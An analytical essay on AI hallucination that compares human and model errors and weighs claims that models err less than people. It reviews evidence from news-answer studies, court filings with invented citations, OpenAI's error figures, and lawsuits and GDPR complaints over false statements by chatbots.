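The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Humans versus Machines* that people and models make mistakes in different ways, which could make people's expectations fit models badly. People say false things because they lie, misremember, fail to think something through, take drugs or suffer from mental disorders. Models have no intentions or financial interests. Marcus says that a single process produces both their true and their false statements, by reconstructing the words that are likely in a context without checking any facts.

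Barros (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate*, thinks the similarities between human and model errors matter more than the differences. He says the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and uses the senses to correct its predictions. When the evidence is weak, people can perceive what the brain predicted instead of what is there, as when somebody walking through a forest at dusk sees a figure among the trees that doesn't exist. Similarly, people with Charles Bonnet syndrome see vivid images after losing some of their sight. Barros argues that a model that invents a reference is also filling a gap with a prediction.

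Neither piece reports an experiment, and parts of Marcus's argument are too strong. Researchers have used probes to find information in models' activations that partly separates right answers from wrong ones, so it is hard to maintain that models have no trace of the difference. It is also no longer true that models never check facts, since the SAFE method uses a language model to check them with Google Search. His description fits a model answering from memory in one pass much better than one with tools.

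Barros reviewed 75 papers, 35 on people and 40 on AI. He selected papers that discussed hallucination or something like it and excluded AI errors unrelated to confabulation. With this selection, he was almost bound to find gap-filling in both people and AI, and his review can't show what share of all human or machine errors gap-filling causes.

The best evidence for a resemblance may come from the cipher experiments. Barros describes perception with the same rule that McCoy and colleagues apply to language models, in which prior expectation fills in where the evidence is unclear. But McCoy and colleagues say they don't claim that a model carries out this calculation. The rule describes a problem, which a brain and a neural network could solve in quite different ways. A direct test would give people and models the same coded sentences, compare how often each wrote "changed" for "chanted",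 and check whether extra time or a warning helped both equally.

Until somebody does that, both positions are plausible at different levels of detail. People and models both fall back on what is likely when they lack information. As Barros accepts, they differ in what can correct them, because a person can turn on a light or ask a friend. The repairs would also differ, since changing the training data could help a model but not a person who sees figures in the dark.

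Barros and Marcus differ more in their practical conclusions than in their evidence. Barros suggests that AI should perhaps hallucinate in a more human way, correcting its errors as it goes. Marcus wants a different kind of machine, in which facts have a more secure place, and says that the existence of human errors does not fix the limitations of current models. He is right on that last point, whatever the causes of the errors turn out to be. A cause shared by human and model errors could make a model's error easier to understand without making its statement true, as with the visual illusions that Bowen Xu discusses.

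### The claim that models hallucinate less than people

In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI models "probably hallucinate less than humans" but in "more surprising ways". He was answering a TechCrunch reporter at a company event in San Francisco, according to BusinessGhana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans*, which reprints the story. He said he suspected this was the case, but that it depended on how one measures hallucination. He argued that hallucination wouldn't prevent AI from reaching human-level intelligence. Madhyamam Online reports that he also said people in professions such as politics and the media often make mistakes.

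Business Today (2025) reports a firmer version of this claim from the VivaTech conference, where Amodei defined hallucination as "confidently saying something that's wrong" and cited internal tests in which Claude models beat people on factual quizzes. The reported remarks did not include the questions, the number of participants or the error rates. A quiz also favours a model, which has read far more than any contestant, and quiz accuracy does not show how often each side declined to answer.

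How a model's errors compare with a person's depends heavily on the measure. Suppose a person and a model face the same 100 obscure questions. The person attempts 10 and gets 6 right, while the model attempts 95 and gets 60 right.

| Measure | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, share of all questions | 6% | 60% |
| Wrong, share of all questions | 4% | 35% |
| Wrong, share of answers given | 40% | 37% |

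The model is far more knowledgeable than the person but makes nearly nine times as many false statements. It does slightly better than the person on the last measure. Amodei's definition fits the second row at least as well as the third, so even with complete data, one reader could take the results as supporting him and another as refuting him.

A fair comparison would give models and people the same questions, the same access to sources, comparable time, and equal freedom to say "I don't know". It would also have to specify which people take part, because a model that beats a random adult on tax law may still do worse than an accountant. Small differences in conditions can matter a lot, as in Lampinen's test with nested sentences.

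Several studies compare people with models but do not meet these conditions. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, people scored 51% on questions where GPT-3.5 scored 52%, and 45% where PaLM 2 scored 47%. But the participants had already seen the model's answer, and they chose the same answer 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. These results reflect how people use a model's help more than how often they make false statements unaided.

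People did far better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, but Lin and colleagues had chosen many of the questions because GPT-3 failed on them. Maynez and colleagues compared summarization systems with journalists, who could draw on knowledge from outside the articles and weren't trying to stay within them. None of these results shows whether a model from 2025 or 2026 makes false statements less often than a person would under the same conditions.

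The second half of Amodei's remark has better support, since the failures on short sums and nearly identical football problems are surprising. They also make the first half less reassuring. Suppose an editor has time to check only the difficult parts of a guidebook. A human writer makes ten errors, nine of them in the difficult parts, so one reaches print. A model makes six errors, but three are in passages that look too easy to check, so three reach print. The editor could catch more errors by learning where models tend to go wrong, but has no reason to judge the two drafts by different standards, since a false opening date misleads a visitor whoever wrote it.

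## Errors found in deployed systems, and legal standards of accuracy

People who rely on a chatbot seldom care how it learned. A reader wants to know who the Pope is, a judge wants the cases in a brief to exist, and a man who looks himself up wants the answer to describe his own life. They all apply the world standard. Readers and judges often apply the source standard too, because they care whether a cited document supports the claim. Evidence from actual use is more directly related to harm than a benchmark score is, but it is much messier.

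### News answers judged by journalists

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest studies of chatbots' news answers. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions based on what audiences had searched for. All four chatbots could search the web.

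The broadcasters had 271 of their own journalists rate 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. The journalists rated accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions. They judged accuracy by the facts on the day of the answer, and counted an accuracy issue as "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader.

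They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing issues were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. An answer with no direct link to a source counted as having a significant sourcing issue even if everything in it was true, so the 45% is not a hallucination rate.

The study's raw counts allow a comparison by standard:

| Share with a significant issue | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
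|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| General accuracy | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Direct quotations, where the answer had any | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% |

Gemini was by far the worst at sourcing, and without it the overall figure for sourcing problems would fall from 31% to about 18%. It had the fewest significant problems with general accuracy, but that advantage disappears when quotations are included, with all four assistants between 18% and 22%.

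Many of the wrong answers were out of date rather than invented. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current Pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. A model answering from memory would naturally name Francis, and Bang and colleagues wouldn't call that a hallucination, because the training text supported the answer. But these assistants could look the answer up. In another case, Copilot said a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. The journalists could identify such errors but couldn't tell whether the model's memory, the search or the summarizing had failed.

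The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they compete with the assistants for readers. They began each question with a request to use their own material, which few users would do, and they didn't have journalists answer the same questions for comparison. But they didn't choose questions to make the assistants fail. The BBC had run an earlier round about six months before, and the share of answers to its own questions with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The two rounds used different questions and partly different product versions, so this is only a rough sign of improvement.

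The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Other organisations ran tests of their own that year, and the results varied widely with the questions:

- Forum AI, a startup, put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, as reported in The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. The startup's own AI model did the grading.
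- NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions built on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots correctly debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and they did better than ordinary search engines at not passing them on unchallenged.
- The fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. They were usually right but sometimes changed their answers from day to day, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*.

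Full Fact traced one of Gemini's errors to a specific cause. Asked how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini answered 12,210. The fact-checkers worked out that it had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from 14,526, the total up to 1 August. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included arrivals on 1 August. The error need not have come from a gap in the model's memory, and a detector looking for invented facts might well have missed it.

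NPR's comparison of chatbots with search engines is particularly useful because people who stop using a chatbot will look for answers somewhere else. The chatbots had an error rate of a quarter, but the search engines did worse. That result concerns false stories that governments were spreading, and it may not hold for questions about tax or medicine.

### Invented citations in court filings

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of legal decisions about filings that contain AI-generated errors, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it had reached 2,334 by 23 November.

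Charlotin normally adds a case to the database only if a court or tribunal has found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he calls a judgment call. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. His coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

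None of this gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. Suppose they prepare 10,000, 5% of which contain an invented case, and judges discuss one in five of those in writing. The database gains 100 cases. If people then prepare 50,000 filings and only 1% contain an invented case, the database again gains 100, although the error rate has fallen by 80%.

The count depends on people's checking as well as the model's errors. A lawyer who looks up every citation removes the invented ones before a judge sees them. A LawDistrict analysis, reported in Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*, found that people without a lawyer accounted for 60% of the US cases. Of 3,609 errors, 53% were invented citations, 26% misdescribed real cases and 20% were false quotations. A clerk can quickly find out that a case doesn't exist but has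 to read the judgment to spot a misdescription, so the database probably misses more of the subtler errors.

Legal Reader described an accelerating problem, with 574 US cases in the first half of 2026 compared with 526 in all of 2025, while Robert describes a decline. Charlotin logged 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Both accounts can be right, since the numbers could fall during 2026 from a level well above 2025's. He largely credits better models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. That is plausible, but lawyers being more careful would also produce a decline, and the latest figures may rise as he finds more decisions.

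Some entries also fit the definition of a hallucination only loosely. In a Brazilian case, a lawyer filed a fable that he had written with ChatGPT. In a Western Australian case, the court said only that a man might have had help from a program such as ChatGPT. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, so its total isn't comparable.

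Calculating a hallucination rate requires a known set of answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites an article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. These figures show that retrieval doesn't eliminate hallucinations, but they are based on test questions and don't measure how many errors reach a court.

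### Developers' measurements of their own traffic

AI companies can see what people actually ask, so they could in principle measure everyday error rates. OpenAI comes closest in its system cards, the documents it publishes about the testing of each new model. For GPT-5.2 it used thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI grader with web access, according to AIgazine:

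| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

These rates are far below those on factuality benchmarks, mostly because people ask chatbots many easy things. The two columns differ because a response contains many claims, so small chances of error add up. At 0.8% per claim, about 15% of responses with 20 independent claims would contain at least one error.

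The size of an improvement also depends on which earlier model is the baseline. GPT-5.2 made about 47% fewer incorrect claims than GPT-5.1 but only about 27% fewer than GPT-5, because GPT-5.1 made more errors than GPT-5.

OpenAI has since tested for hallucinations on harder material, including user-flagged cases in the GPT-5.6 system card. For GPT-5.5 Instant, the company claimed 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations of this kind, and 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about subjects such as medicine and law, according to Feedbagel's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*. A patient can't judge the risk of a false answer from "52.5% fewer" without the starting rate, because it could mean a drop from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to just under 1%.

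Testing on flagged conversations may also overstate a new model's improvement. Suppose an old model and a new one each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, but only 5 of those are the same. If users flag the old model's 20 errors and the new model is tested on those questions, it gets only 5 wrong and appears to make 75% fewer errors, even though the two models are equally accurate. How much this affects OpenAI's figures depends on which models' answers the users had flagged. An automated grader with web access will also tend to mark an error as correct if many web pages repeat it.

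### Whether the mechanism is a defence

When a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence (Law Society of Ireland, *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, 2025). In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority.

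The complaint rests on Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which also applies in Norway. It requires personal data to be accurate, and whoever processes the data must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccuracies. This is a world standard applied to each person individually. A model that is right about 999 people in 1,000 would score very well on a benchmark, even if it falsely said that the remaining person had been convicted of murder.

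noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to eliminate inaccurate results. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority by June 2025. The complaint was still pending about 20 months after it was filed, on the latest version of noyb's case page, so no regulator has yet decided whether ChatGPT's answer broke the rule.

In a smaller case that noyb brought in 2024 over a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said that it couldn't correct such data and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. That may well be true, since a model has no single entry for a birthday that an engineer could edit. But the date is still wrong, and the explanation doesn't settle whether a company may offer a product that it can't correct.

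The same article describes how ChatGPT falsely accused a court reporter of crimes he had covered. His name would often have appeared near accounts of crimes in the training data, which explains the mistake. But the explanation is of little use to the reporter, because his neighbours will see only the false answer.

ChatGPT no longer repeats the story about Holmen, which noyb attributes to its access to the internet. A search can give the model a correct page without changing what it would answer from memory. Users no longer see the error, at least while the search works, but researchers can't tell from the new answer what the model learned.

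In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a passenger had asked the airline's website chatbot about a reduced fare after a death in the family. The chatbot's answer, that he could apply for the reduction after travelling, was wrong. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for that answer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, and found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

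Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the case didn't directly test whether such an explanation would matter. The chatbot may not have been a large language model, since the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release. The tribunal's reasoning would still apply to one, because it depends on whose website it was and what care the company took.

Lawyers who blamed ChatGPT for invented cases have had little success either. In Mata v. Avianca (2023), two attorneys cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, then submitted supposed copies of them that ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm. According to Charlotin's summary, the judge punished them less for the original mistake than for failing to check the cases and standing by them after the court had questioned them.

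A US court ruled for the developer in Walters v. OpenAI (2025), a defamation suit in Georgia. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled this way partly because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT can be wrong and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. It also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent. A system's known fallibility, together with a warning, can therefore help a defendant, because liability for defamation depends on how a reasonable reader would understand a statement and whether the publisher was at fault.

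noyb's lawyer rejects that kind of argument under the GDPR. In remarks republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he says that showing users "a tiny disclaimer" isn't enough when a company spreads false information. The two positions can coexist, since the laws protect different things. In all these cases, the way the software works could bear on blame, on what a reader should have believed, or on what correction is feasible. Nobody needed it to decide whether the statement was true.

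### Rules that look beyond accuracy

Some lawyers think regulators already rely too heavily on accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a working paper from a joint forum of Stanford Law School and the University of Vienna, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) describe an "accuracy paradox". As a system becomes more accurate, people trust it more and check it less, so the remaining errors can do more damage. They say that EU law puts accuracy at the centre of compliance, while US law is a patchwork that allows more flexibility but lacks coherent safeguards.

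The paradox is arithmetically possible. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and wary users catch 80% of the errors, which leaves 4. If a better version gets 5 wrong but its trusting users catch only 10% of the errors, an average of 4.5 remain. But checking would have to drop very sharply. If users still caught half of the errors, an average of only 2.5 would remain.

Zihao Li and colleagues also worry about harms that a fact-checker would miss, such as flattery, subtle manipulation and a narrowing of the views people encounter. These concerns are real, and a selection of true statements can mislead. But Li and colleagues define hallucination to include oversimplified, sycophantic and biased output as well as fabrication. A regulator who used the word so broadly would find it hard to tell whether hallucination had gone up or down.

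They don't oppose improving accuracy, but want rules that also cover transparency, diversity of sources and the expression of uncertainty. Expressing uncertainty has the best experimental support of these, since Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's confidence. The standard disclaimer can't show how confident the model is in a particular answer, because it appears under every answer, true or false. Holmen's neighbours would have seen the same warning under the correct name of his home town as under the false claim about the murders.
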